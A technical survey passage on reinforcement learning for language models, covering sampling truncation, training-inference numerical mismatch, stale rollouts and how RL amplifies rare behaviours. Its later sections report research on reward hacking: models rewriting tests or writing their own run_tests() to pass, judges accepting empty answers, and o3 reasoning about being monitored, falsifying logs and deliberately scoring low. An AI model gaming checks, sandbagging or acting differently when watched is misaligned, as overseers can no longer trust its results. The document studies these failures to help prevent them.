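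The Reflection team follows the same approach, sampling at T = 1 with top-p 0.99. Long rollouts give the sampler many chances to draw an improbable token that derails the reasoning or spoils a tool call, so even light truncation may save some rollouts. The team evaluated its checkpoints at the same settings, which is still uncommon among published projects, so those scores describe the truncated distribution that RL acted on.

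The trainer has to reuse the saved sets, because recomputing them can give different ones. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) measured this with three cooperating agents. When the software rescored the finished text, small numerical differences moved tokens across the cut, changing the kept set for 0.4%, 0.8% and 2.5% of the agents' tokens, respectively. Later runs in the study saved the sets. The researchers also checked, for a sample of prompts, that ∇log π averaged zero at each token, as the policy gradient requires. This test is useful for any combination of temperature and truncation.

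Using the same truncation mask in sampling and training doesn't determine how the model behaves without truncation. Adding the same amount to every logit inside the kept set leaves the masked probabilities unchanged, so the reward gives no direct signal about how much probability lies outside the set. With top-p 0.99, up to 1% of the probability can lie outside at each token. If the average is 0.1%, about 63% of 1,000-token answers sampled without truncation will contain at least one token that the training sampler could not have drawn at that point.

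Developers can avoid the problem by turning truncation off. The experiments in *Stale but Stable* used T = 1 with no top-p or top-k cut, which the paper describes as the simpler alternative. Neither the paper nor the two model reports compare this with a shared mask, so there is little public evidence on which gives better training.

### Rollouts from older weights

Even with matching settings, rollouts stop being on-policy once the weights change. Developers often split a large batch into smaller ones and make several updates, so every update after the first uses rollouts from an earlier policy. Long tasks increase the delay between sampling and training. In Beam's training, the median rollout took about 12 minutes, but roughly one step in five included a rollout of more than six hours. The team updates the sampler's weights while rollouts are in progress, so different parts of one rollout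 can come from different versions of the model. On average, sampled tokens were five versions old.

The effect on the probabilities was modest. Right after a restart, when the rollouts came from the current weights, the sampler and trainer diverged by 0.000087 nats per token, compared with a median of 0.00022 over the whole run. Delay therefore probably accounts for more than half of the usual divergence, and numerical differences for most of the rest.

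Longer delays can do more harm. Zhao and colleagues compared their on-policy method with a variant that used the same sampling settings and filter but generated data for 50 training steps at a time. The on-policy version quickly shortened its answers and kept its accuracy, while the variant shortened them only modestly and became much less accurate.

Some developers drop answers that have become too improbable under the current policy. DeepSeek-AI does this only for answers with a negative advantage, and measures the change against the probabilities that the inference engine returned, so the check covers both delay and software differences. *CARM* (2026), which measures the change differently, tested its own rule with and without this restriction on Qwen3.5-9B. Accuracy on three years of AIME problems was 75.6% when the rule applied to all answers and 60.3% when it applied only to those with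 a negative advantage. This doesn't show that DeepSeek-AI's version has the same weakness, but it suggests that correct answers can also be too far off-policy to learn from.

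## Can the probabilities disagree even when the settings match?

Two programs can load the same weights, read the same text at the same temperature and still give the next token different probabilities, because they round and add numbers differently. Most RL systems generate rollouts with one program and compute the updates with another, so a run can be off-policy before any weight has changed. This difference in probabilities, called training-inference mismatch, is usually tiny on average, but experiments show that it can stop a model from learning or make a run collapse after hundreds of good steps.

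### Why there are two programs

Generating text and training on it are different computing jobs. A sampler must produce each answer one token at a time and gains speed by working on many answers together. A trainer already has the finished text, so it can process all positions at once, but it must store intermediate results to compute the gradient. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems*, a 2026 lecture by Yao, Liu and colleagues, lists VeRL, OpenRLHF and Slime as RL systems that combine a fast inference engine (vLLM or SGLang) with a separate training program (FSDP or Megatron).

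Both programs have to round, and the usual 16-bit number format, BF16, keeps only eight significant binary digits, so a stored value can be off by about 0.4%. Rounding also makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. In BF16 the next number after 1 is 1.0078, so 1 + 0.003 rounds back to 1, and adding another 0.003 still gives 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, and 1 + 0.006 rounds up to 1.0078. GPUs usually keep running sums in a more precise format, which makes the errors smaller, but the result still depends on the order.

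Several ordinary engineering choices change that order or magnify its effect:

- Kernels are small GPU programs that each carry out one operation. Inference engines use kernels built for fast generation, some of which don't work for training.
- Batching affects how a kernel divides up its work. The same text can get slightly different logits depending on how many other answers the software processes at the same time.
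- Parallel layout is the way several GPUs share one calculation. Each GPU adds up its own part before the system combines the partial sums, so a different number of GPUs groups the terms differently.
- Expert routing applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. If two experts have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can swap them, and the token then passes through different weights.

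*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares a sampler and a trainer on a sentence that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving an AIME problem, which begins "The problem states that there exist real numbers". The two programs gave most tokens nearly the same probability. But after "states", the sampler's most probable token was "that", while the trainer gave 56% to a colon followed by line breaks. In a GRPO run with Qwen3-1.7B, the average gap in log-probability was small in every batch, but the largest gaps were close to 1, a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

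### From a rounding difference to a biased update

Suppose the sampler draws a token that it gives a probability of 10%, while the trainer, with the same weights, gives it 12.8%, a difference of 0.25 in log-probability. If the update divides the trainer's probability by the sampler's, the importance ratio is 1.28 before training has changed anything, which is outside the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. As in the earlier temperature example, clipping then removes the token's contribution in good answers but not in bad ones, so the token loses probability for reasons unrelated to the reward.

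Dirhoussi, Gallouédec and colleagues (2026) call this phantom clipping in *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL*. They found it while testing Hugging Face's TRL library on a very easy task, where the reward was minus the number of tokens in the answer. The best policy is to end every answer immediately. Qwen3-0.6B should learn this within 100 steps, but whether it did depended on the number formats and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update.

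| Trainer's weights | Trainer's arithmetic | vLLM | Learning rate | Did it learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | BF16 | BF16 | 0.000001 | Yes |
| 32-bit | 32-bit | BF16 | 0.000001 | No |
| 32-bit | 32-bit | 32-bit | 0.000001 | Yes |
| 32-bit | 32-bit | BF16 | 0.00001 | Yes |
| BF16 | BF16 | BF16 | 0.000001 | No |
| BF16 | BF16 | BF16 | 0.00001 | Yes |
| FP16 | FP16 | FP16 | 0.000001 | Yes |

The failure with BF16 weights has a different cause, since both programs used the same precision. Most updates were too small to change a BF16 weight. For example, adding 0.003 to 1 in BF16 gives 1.

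In the failed run with 32-bit arithmetic, the trainer's log-probabilities differed from a BF16 calculation with the same weights by 0.076 on average and by up to 3.05 for individual tokens. At the third step, when the policy had barely moved, clipping affected 13.5% of tokens, compared with 1.0% in the run with BF16 arithmetic on both sides. The reward stayed between about −101 and −96, while in the matched run it rose from −109 to −20.

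Dirhoussi and colleagues then changed one part of the failing run at a time. The run learned when they fixed the ratio at 1, and also when they computed the ratio from a BF16 pass but kept the 32-bit gradient. It also learned with the faulty ratio when they widened the clipping range so far that almost no token fell outside it, so the mismatch harmed training mainly through clipping.

A large gap can be harmless if it isn't included in the ratio. In the repaired runs, the average gap rose as high as 9. This happened because nearly every token became rare once the model had learned to stop immediately, and rounding errors are much larger for rare tokens.

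The task was a toy problem, and mixing 32-bit arithmetic with BF16 creates a larger gap than using BF16 on both sides. Dirhoussi and colleagues consider the gap negligible in practice when both sides use the same precision. Longer runs on harder tasks suggest that even this smaller gap can matter.

### Collapses in longer runs

Yao, Liu and colleagues described the problem in August 2025, with experiments on Qwen2.5-32B. Their workshop paper, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* (2025), reports that correcting for the mismatch improved ordinary BF16 training. With the correction, 8-bit rollouts led to about the same final performance as BF16 rollouts.

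*When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li et al., September 2025), from a team at ByteDance, describes four failed GRPO runs. The team was training Qwen3-14B-Base to solve problems with tools over several turns, using 1,024 rollouts per step (16 for each of 64 prompts). In all four runs, the gradients suddenly became enormous and the model collapsed, and the usual fixes didn't help. Some runs made a single update per batch, so stale weights could not explain every failure, and the team diagnosed the mismatch by elimination. They have since limited their claims to the runs that support them and corrected several derivations and readings of figures.

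A direct test needs a comparison run with no mismatch. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* introduces VeXact, a rollout engine that uses the trainer's model code and kernels and adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. Its log-probabilities match the trainer's to the last bit. The paper compares VeXact with vLLM using REINFORCE, which has no clipping and makes one update per batch.

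With vLLM, the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B improved on maths problems for 280 steps, but then its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its AIME 2024 score from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, it kept improving and reached a reward of 0.753 and an AIME 2024 score of 0.534. Training was also more stable with VeXact for Qwen3-1.7B, which has no expert routing, so routing cannot be the only cause of the instability.

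With GRPO, the trainer can recompute the "old" probabilities or use the ones that the sampler recorded. Neither method prevented the decline with Qwen3-1.7B.

| Rollout engine | Source of old probabilities | Training reward |
|---|---|---|
| VeXact | identical in both programs | stays around 0.93 |
| vLLM | recomputed by the trainer | falls from 0.87 to 0.40 by step 650, partly recovers, then is near zero after about step 1,665 |
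| vLLM | recorded by the sampler | falls to about 0.4 |

Recomputing the probabilities hides the mismatch because every ratio starts at 1. The KL estimates based on these ratios stayed almost flat for the first 700 steps, even though the reward was already falling.

Using the sampler's record gives the right denominator, but the gradient is still computed on the trainer's version of the model. An update that makes a token more probable in the trainer can make it less probable in the sampler. In the first ten steps of a test on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 17.3% of token log-probabilities moved against the sign of their advantage after an update, compared with none when using VeXact.

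The GRPO result held with two more random seeds, another maths dataset and a small Llama model. This is the best evidence so far that mismatch alone can cause a collapse, although it covers only maths and models with up to 30 billion parameters.

### Reweighting and discarding rollouts

Truncated importance sampling multiplies each token's contribution to the update by

min(π_trainer / π_sampler, C)

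where both probabilities come from the same weights and C is a cap, often 2. The token in the earlier example gets a weight of 0.128 / 0.10 = 1.28. If the sampler gives a token 1% and the trainer gives it 5%, the full correction would be 5, but the cap reduces it to 2. This keeps a few extreme tokens from dominating the batch, at the cost of some bias. Masked importance sampling gives such a token no weight at all.

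A ratio for the whole answer would also correct for the text that comes before each token, but small differences compound across tokens. Li and Liu (2025) give a bound on the variance of this estimate that grows as (1 + χ²)ⁿ, where n is the answer's length in tokens and χ² measures the spread of a single token's ratio. If χ² is 0.001, this factor is 2.7 for 1,000 tokens and about 22,000 for 10,000. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) seeks an alternative to reweighting because of this problem.

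Many developers therefore discard answers with too much mismatch. In the tests against VeXact, filtering by the gap between the trainer's and the sampler's old probabilities worked better than filtering by the gap between the current policy and the sampler, which also includes what the model has just learned. Combining the first filter with truncated importance sampling brought the reward close to that of the mismatch-free run. But *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* warns that choosing thresholds is largely guesswork without such a reference run.

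An answer's measured mismatch also depends on how its token ratios are combined. The geometric mean, a common choice, lets opposite errors cancel. Two tokens with ratios of 10 and 0.1 have a geometric mean of 1, although both probabilities are off by a factor of ten. *CARM* takes the absolute value of each log-ratio before averaging, which gives these two tokens a score of 10. In a batch of 1,024 answers from Qwen3.5-4B, the two rules, each with its own threshold, gave the same result for 828. Another 195 passed only the geometric-mean test, and one passed only CARM's.

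The table gives average accuracy on four sets of competition problems after training with each rule.

| Rule | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra masking | 43.69% | 64.13% |
| IcePop, which masks single tokens | 36.91% | 57.90% |
| TRM, which rejects answers by their worst token | 54.80% | 66.92% |
| Geometric mean | 61.59% | 67.29% |
| CARM | 63.45% | 70.42% |

CARM and the geometric mean each discarded between 52% and 56% of the answers, so the difference between them comes from which answers they kept. Generating answers takes up much of the computing time, so discarding more than half of them wastes a lot of it. The best rule may also depend on the task. IcePop did worse than no extra masking on maths, but in a separate test on code it averaged 65.43%, compared with 58.44% without masking and 68.31% with CARM.

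These scores don't isolate numerical mismatch, because CARM's ratios compare the current policy with the sampler and so include the effect of older weights. Masking is also not always on. For example, the training library Swift has a rule that drops only answers with negative advantages, but it is off by default.

### Making the programs agree

Developers can also reduce the disagreement at its source. FP16, another 16-bit format, has three more bits of precision than BF16, so its rounding is about eight times finer, but it covers a narrower range of values. Dirhoussi and colleagues recommend using FP16 in both programs if the hardware and software support it. Otherwise, they recommend BF16 arithmetic in both, with the trainer's weights stored in 32 bits. If the trainer has to use 32-bit arithmetic, an extra BF16 pass at every step can provide a ratio unaffected by the difference in precision.

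Using the same number format for training and sampling can matter more than using a precise one. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) reports that with BF16 training and 8-bit rollouts, the mismatch got worse as mixture-of-experts models grew. Using the 8-bit format for both removed the part of the mismatch that came from the different formats. For mixture-of-experts models, developers can also record which experts the sampler chose and have the trainer use the same ones. Both measures leave some rounding differences.

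The only complete solution is to make the two programs compute probabilities that match bit for bit. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes how engineers did this with vLLM and the training program TorchTitan. They checked every kernel used to compute the probabilities and gave TorchTitan the same operations as vLLM. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, the KL divergence between the two programs was exactly zero, and the model reached a higher reward in fewer steps than with ordinary kernels.

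The version with identical arithmetic was 2.4 times slower. It is also fragile, because the two programs still have separate copies of the model code, and a slight change to either can bring the mismatch back. The demonstration alternated between generating and training on one machine, which avoids stale weights but is uncommon in large runs. If the sampler is several updates behind the trainer, its rollouts are off-policy even when the arithmetic is identical.

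### Numerical fault or optimisation problem?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, argue that the mismatch grows as the optimisation goes wrong, rather than being a fixed numerical fault. Three of them, Yingru Li, Jiacai Liu and Qian Liu, also worked on the ByteDance study, so the two papers disagree partly because some of the researchers changed their minds.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 13,000 maths problems at T = 1, using vLLM and FSDP with one update per batch. Validation accuracy collapsed at around step 300, just as the gap between the two programs' probabilities rose sharply. The gradients had also been growing, which the researchers interpret as noise because a model that already fits its training problems should need smaller corrections.

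When they cut the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.0000001, the gap stayed small, even though the software and precision were unchanged. Switching to FP16 did not prevent the collapse. Token-level truncation was the only importance sampling correction they tried that prevented it. The other corrections delayed the collapse, but most of those runs then collapsed more completely than the uncorrected run.

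Their remedy is a learning-rate schedule based on answer length. In their runs, the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 within a few steps, around step 100. They prove that the gradient error caused by mismatch is at most proportional to the square of the answer length, so tripling the length raises this limit ninefold, though the actual error may grow less. The schedule halves the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its initial value. Each interval is about 1.8 times the number of steps that training took to reach the surge in length.

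For the 4-billion-parameter model, the surge came at about step 110. Halving the rate every 125 or 204 steps kept training stable, but halving it every 250 steps only delayed the collapse. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the surge came at step 90, and halving the rate every 160 steps worked best. The evidence for the factor of 1.8 is therefore limited to two related models and one type of task.

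The learning-rate result is hard to explain if the mismatch is a constant property of the software. The Hugging Face experiment also supports Zhang, Li and colleagues on this point, because the spread of the gap grew almost sixfold in 50 steps with no change in software. However, if optimisation alone caused the collapses, the VeXact runs should have collapsed too, and they did not. FP16 doesn't settle the question, because it makes rounding finer without making the two programs identical.

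The two views are compatible if rounding creates the error and training determines how large and harmful it becomes. On current evidence, removing the mismatch is the better-tested fix, while changing the learning rate is much easier. A lower rate won't help in every case, since raising it tenfold rescued the mismatched run on Hugging Face's toy task. A useful test, which neither study reports, would be to repeat the Qwen3-4B-Base experiment with bit-identical programs and the original learning rate. If the run still collapsed near step 300, numerical mismatch could not be the cause.

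### What a configuration file leaves out

A configuration file may record T = 1, top-p 1 and the name of the model, but it doesn't usually record which kernel the software chose, how many other answers were in the batch or which expert the router picked. Two runs with identical files can therefore sample from different distributions. RL rewards the sampler's outputs, so an evaluator measuring a behaviour's base rate before training should use the same inference engine as the training run, with the same version, precision and type of GPU.

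If that isn't possible, the evaluator can score the same text with both programs and compare the results token by token. An average over all tokens may hide the differences that matter for rare behaviour. After 50 steps of Hugging Face's mismatched run, the gap in log-probability was about 0.02 for common tokens. It was about 0.1 for tokens with a probability near 1 in 22,000, a change of roughly 10% in their probability, and between 0.5 and 1 for the very rarest tokens.

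A 10% error in a base rate is small compared with the sevenfold drop that lowering T from 1 to 0.7 can cause. Greedy decoding is more sensitive to rounding because a tiny difference can change which token is most probable, as with "that" and the colon. The rest of the output may then differ.

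## What does RL do with behaviour it samples rarely or never?

RL acts directly only on sampled answers, so whether training rewards good behaviour and penalises bad behaviour depends on how often each appears in the rollouts and whether its reward differs from those of the other answers in its group. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that measurements taken before training can predict quite well which shortcut a model will learn first. They are less reliable for predicting when the shortcut will take over, and poor at predicting how the model will behave at the end of training.

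### The chance of appearing in a group

If each rollout shows a behaviour with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a group of G rollouts contains it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^G

In the earlier example, the probability of a false claim that the tests passed was 1% at T = 1, 0.14% at T = 0.7 and 0.01% at T = 0.5. The table gives the chance that a group contains this claim.

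| Rate per rollout | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.14% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 8.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.16% | 0.65% |

In a batch of 512 prompts with 16 rollouts each, about 76 groups would contain a false claim at T = 1, 11 at T = 0.7 and fewer than one at T = 0.5.

These figures assume the same rate on every prompt. Suppose instead that the model makes the false claim half the time on 2% of the prompts and never on the rest. The average is still 1%, but only about 10 of the 512 groups would contain the claim, and nearly all of those would also contain honest answers. If the model always makes the claim on 1% of the prompts and never on the rest, no group contains both kinds of answer. GRPO then has no honest answer to compare with a false one in the same group, even if the reward penalises every false claim. An evaluator therefore needs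 the rate on each prompt as well as the average.

### Prompts that teach at only one temperature

When every sample in a group gets the same reward, the rewards give GRPO no direction for updating the model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of reward errors, notes that such groups are common even when the program that checks the answers is correct. Hugging Face's TRL library logs the share of samples in these groups as `frac_reward_zero_std`.

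Developers often try to avoid wasted groups by testing prompts in advance and keeping those the model sometimes solves. This works only if they test at the training temperature. Suppose a problem takes 200 correct choices in a row, each between two options, and the model solves it half the time at T = 0.6, so it looks like an ideal training problem. At T = 1, mistakes are common enough that the model solves it 0.14% of the time, and only 2% of groups of 16 contain a success.

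A developer can also make the opposite mistake. If a problem depends on one choice and the model picks the right approach 3% of the time at T = 1, it picks that approach 0.3% of the time at T = 0.6. A developer who draws 16 answers at T = 0.6 has a 95% chance of seeing no success and would probably drop the problem as too hard, but in training at T = 1, 39% of groups of 16 would contain a success.

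### How fast a rewarded shortcut grows

Suppose the policy has two options for a prompt, a shortcut with probability p and an honest attempt with probability 1 − p. Let z = log(p / (1 − p)) be the log-odds of the shortcut, and let r_s and r_h be the average rewards of the shortcut and the honest attempt. The expected reward is

J = p × r_s + (1 − p) × r_h

With a two-option softmax, p changes at the rate p(1 − p) as z changes, so

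dJ/dz = p(1 − p)(r_s − r_h)

A gradient step changes the log-odds in proportion to this product. The change is small when either option is rare, because the update depends on comparing the two.

GRPO usually divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a shortcut sampled with probability p always earns r_s and an honest attempt always earns r_h, this standard deviation is |r_s − r_h| × √(p(1 − p)) in a large group. The log-odds then move in proportion to √(p(1 − p)), and only the sign of the reward gap matters. A shortcut that earns 0.01 more than an honest attempt grows as fast as one that earns 1 more.

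In smaller groups, the square-root relationship holds only if the shortcut is common enough to appear in most of them. A group in which a share q of the rollouts take the shortcut pushes the log-odds by √(q(1 − q)), so a group without the shortcut gives no push. If p is well below 1/G, most groups contain no shortcut and most of the others contain exactly one. The average push is then about p × √(G − 1), or 3.9p for groups of 16, so it falls in proportion to p.

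The table shows how long a shortcut takes to reach 50% during training, relative to one that starts at 1%. The calculation assumes average updates and a constant learning rate.

| Starting rate | No division | Division, very large groups | Division, groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.14% | 6.7 | 2.7 | 5.9 |
| 0.01% | 91 | 10 | 78 |

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the updates larger. For a shortcut that appears in 1% of samples and has a reward gap of 1, the average update in groups of 16 is about four times as large as without the division. But the division does little to help very rare behaviour catch up with more common behaviour.

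### What evaluation misses and what training misses

An evaluator who samples one answer to each of 500 prompts at T = 0.5 has a 95% chance of never seeing a shortcut that the model takes 1% of the time at T = 1. The first large batch sampled at T = 1 would contain dozens of examples. On a problem that the model almost never solves without the shortcut, an answer that uses it may be the only one in its group to get a reward. In a group of 16 rollouts, that answer's advantage is √15, or about 3.9, the highest that GRPO can give a single answer when rewards are 0 or 1.

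If the behaviour earns less than the alternative, the same formulas apply with the sign reversed, so the penalty gets weaker as the fault becomes rarer. Each halving of the fault's rate takes about twice as long as the one before, so reducing it from 0.5% to 0.25% takes about twice as long as reducing it from 1% to 0.5%. RL alone can therefore make a fault rare fairly quickly but never eliminates it.

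A rare fault may also escape the penalty. In a run of 76,800 rollouts, a fault with a rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 46% chance of never appearing, yet a million answers to users would contain about ten cases. The fault will be even rarer in training than in deployment if training uses a lower temperature, or truncates the distribution when deployment doesn't. RL may still change the fault's rate indirectly, because an update on one kind of answer alters weights that affect others, but the reward doesn't control the direction of that change.

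### Which shortcut grows first

The formula suggests that a shortcut's growth depends on how often the policy samples it and how much reward it receives. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on maths problems. The only reward came from a judge, a second language model that compared each answer with the correct one. These judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:".

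Before training, the researchers measured how often the policy produced each of 14 such patterns and how often the judge accepted it. For each pattern, they multiplied the two rates by the 256 rollouts in each step to get its exposure, the expected number of rewards per step at the start of training.

The original model produced the patterns too rarely for the experiment. Only 19 of 174,760 answers matched any of them, and three control runs of 300 steps showed no exploitation. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers, replacing some of them with the patterns in amounts that varied by pattern. They also tested pairs of patterns, chosen so that one was more frequent and the judge accepted the other more often. The table shows how many times each measure identified the first pattern the model exploited.

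| Measure before training | 12 main runs with exploitation | 6 runs with two patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 |
| Judge's acceptance rate alone | 6 | 2 |
| Policy's rate alone | 2 | 4 |

Halving the exposure roughly doubled the number of steps before exploitation began. This fits the small-group formula better than the square-root one, since the run used groups of 8 and the patterns initially earned rewards in at most a few percent of rollouts. If the same relationship holds at much lower rates, the control runs would have needed about 70 times as many steps as the slowest case of exploitation. The control runs therefore show only that 300 steps were not enough for exploitation to begin, not that the original model was safe from these patterns.

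To become more common, a shortcut has to get a higher reward than the policy's other answers, as the reward gap in the formula implies. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems. On those, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all answers early in training, so an accepted shortcut had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted almost two thirds, and the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8. In one run, the judge accepted a pattern 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the policy's answers overall, and the pattern didn't become more common.

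Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that suggests the same thing, in which Egashira and colleagues made the reward accept wrong answers that contained a certain word. When the word was "python", accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct reward. When it was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not learn to exploit the word when the reward accepted such answers only half the time. Across the experiments, the damage tracked the word's initial frequency multiplied by its advantage.

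Exposure predicts only which shortcut wins first. In three of the six runs with two patterns, the other pattern later replaced the first winner. Once nearly every answer in a group uses the same shortcut, another can spread only if the judge accepts it more often, so the judge's acceptance rate then matters more than the starting rate. The evidence comes from one small model and covers only shortcuts the researchers already knew about.

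### When it takes over

RL can quickly make rare shortcuts common. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), an informal study by a company that sells AI training services, trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write stories about an ancient forest. In each run, the reward secretly favoured a different word.

| Word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half the stories contained it |
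|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |

Prime Intellect's data don't establish its conclusion that no shortcut is too rare for RL to find, since even the rarest word, "Tuesday", already appeared in about one story in 640. The percentages exactly match 1, 2, 3, 10 and 50 cases in 640 stories. If the company measured them on a sample of that size, the true rate for "Tuesday" could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.9%.

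Other rewards can slow a shortcut down. In another set of runs, Prime Intellect combined the hidden reward for using a word with a visible reward for following writing instructions. The word took over after 38 steps when the instructions were practically impossible to follow, after 47 to 51 steps when they were trivial, and after 58 to 77 steps when the model could gradually get better at following them. Two runs that start with the same rate of the shortcut can therefore differ in how soon it takes over.

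Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, found larger differences in code training. They told the model in the prompt that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate its solution, but did not show the function, so the model could write its own and pass. They define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half the rollouts exploit this loophole. Some models that hacked more often before training reached onset later than models that hacked less often. For the same starting model, onset also depended on the learning rate, the order of the prompts and the number of rollouts per prompt. More rollouts could make onset earlier, which is consistent with the group formula. Putting easy problems first also made it earlier, perhaps because the later, harder batches contained few honest solutions to compete with the hacks.

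Their alternative to a single starting rate is a simulation:

1. The researchers sample the starting model many times on each prompt and record the shares of correct solutions, hacks and other answers.
2. For each simulated step, the program draws answers at random according to those shares.
3. It then adjusts the shares on every prompt, using effects that it has learned from completed RL runs. Hacking on one prompt can make hacking more likely on others.
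4. It repeats the process to the end of the run, and simulates the whole run 100 times to get a range of onset times.

Deng and colleagues fitted the program to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the median onset in eight kinds of run with a 4-billion-parameter model. Its average error was 11.3%. Estimates from five real runs of the same kind had an error of 23.5%, which shows how much chance affects the timing. Both methods had an error of exactly zero for one of the eight kinds, probably because neither the real nor the simulated runs reached the threshold. Without that kind, the program's average error is about 13%.

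The simulation needs finished runs with the same loophole and the same pool of prompts, so it can't predict what will happen with a loophole that nobody has seen. Its predictions also apply only to sampling at T = 0.7 with top-p 0.95, because all the training used those settings.

RL can amplify a rare fault rather than the most common one. In a second environment, a program could earn full reward by passing only the examples shown in the prompt. At first, most programs that did so were ordinary failed attempts, and few hard-coded the example answers. Hard-coding still came to dominate during training.

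### Starting rates that all look like zero

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles as two files, one for the solution and one with the test. A model could earn the reward by solving the puzzle, changing its numbers or rewriting the test. When eight instruction-tuned models went straight into RL, two learned to cheat and the other six got better at the puzzles.

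The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, of which roughly 1.2% cheated. The models still almost never cheated when RL began, but during RL Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at cheating rates of 80% to 90%, while Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero. A starting rate near zero therefore didn't show whether cheating would increase. Rates of 0.5% and 0.001% can look the same in a small sample, although the wait for the rarer behaviour is roughly 500 times as long under the formula for small groups.

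Fine-tuning also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the test in almost every case, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat through RL alone, changed the puzzle's target number. After training, the larger model cheated in 96.3% of answers with greedy decoding and 85.0% at T = 1, so an evaluation at T = 1 would understate how often it cheats for users who choose greedy decoding. The smaller model cheated in about 60% of answers at both settings.

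The prompt can also affect how quickly a model learns a behaviour. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models learned to exploit coding tests very slowly under RL unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried to estimate exploit rates too low to count directly. They started the model's reasoning with text that tends to lead to exploits, then used importance ratios to correct for how unlikely that text was. At the earliest checkpoint, they estimated a rate of 3 in a billion, whereas ordinary sampling found about 3 in 10,000. Most early exploits came from reasoning that never mentioned cheating or bypassing the tests, so prompts that encouraged deliberate cheating missed them. The trend in the estimates still identified which exploits would become common, but the test mainly compared a model trained on exploits with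 models trained on other data. The models were also trained with supervised fine-tuning, so nobody yet knows how well the method works in RL.

### When random rewards improve a model

RL can also strengthen useful behaviour that the reward doesn't select for. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math models became substantially better at maths even when the rewards were random, depended only on format or favoured wrong answers. One explanation is that these models already sometimes reasoned in code, which helped them solve problems, and RL made them do it more often.

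With random rewards, the reward gap in the growth formula and the expected policy-gradient update are both zero. The improvement must come from something else, such as chance or clipping, and later papers disagree about the cause.

- *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training makes the models retrieve answers they have memorised.
- *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy. It also points out that Qwen-Math's scores before training depend heavily on the prompt format, the baseline problem described earlier.
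- *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two starting models on identical rollouts with identical random rewards, and one changed more than the other. It argues that some random updates happen to reinforce useful behaviour, provided the starting model can already produce it.

All three explanations depend on what the model could do before RL. Improved accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the reward identified good answers. A developer can check whether it did by repeating the training with random rewards.

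### Behaviour that changes outside the training prompts

A base rate describes where training starts, and the growth formula covers only the prompts and behaviours that RL rewards. Neither would have predicted what OpenAI researchers report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). They studied checkpoints from part of the RL training of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. Over this period, the model increasingly reasoned about how its answers might be graded or monitored, which the researchers call metagaming.

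The share of answers on alignment tests in which the model said it might be being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. The training tasks included no such tests, so RL never rewarded or penalised the model's answers to them. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase in metagaming, which also occurred in a test where reasoning length hardly changed. Some words the model used for oversight, such as "watchers" and "scoreboard", were rare at first and took on this meaning only during training, so a keyword search based on the starting model's outputs would have missed them.

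More reasoning about oversight did not always go with worse behaviour. In a test where the model could give a safety board false survey answers, it reasoned more about oversight, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. The next table compares the model at the end of this RL phase with the released model on three other tests.

| Test | Metagaming after this RL phase | Metagaming at release |
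|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| An impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Deliberately scoring low on a test | 23.5% | 54.5% |

The same later training had opposite effects on two related behaviours. It cut misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7% in the log test but raised them from 1.7% to 10.8% in the low-scoring test. OpenAI's researchers don't yet know whether the model in the log test stopped reasoning about oversight or only stopped writing such thoughts down.

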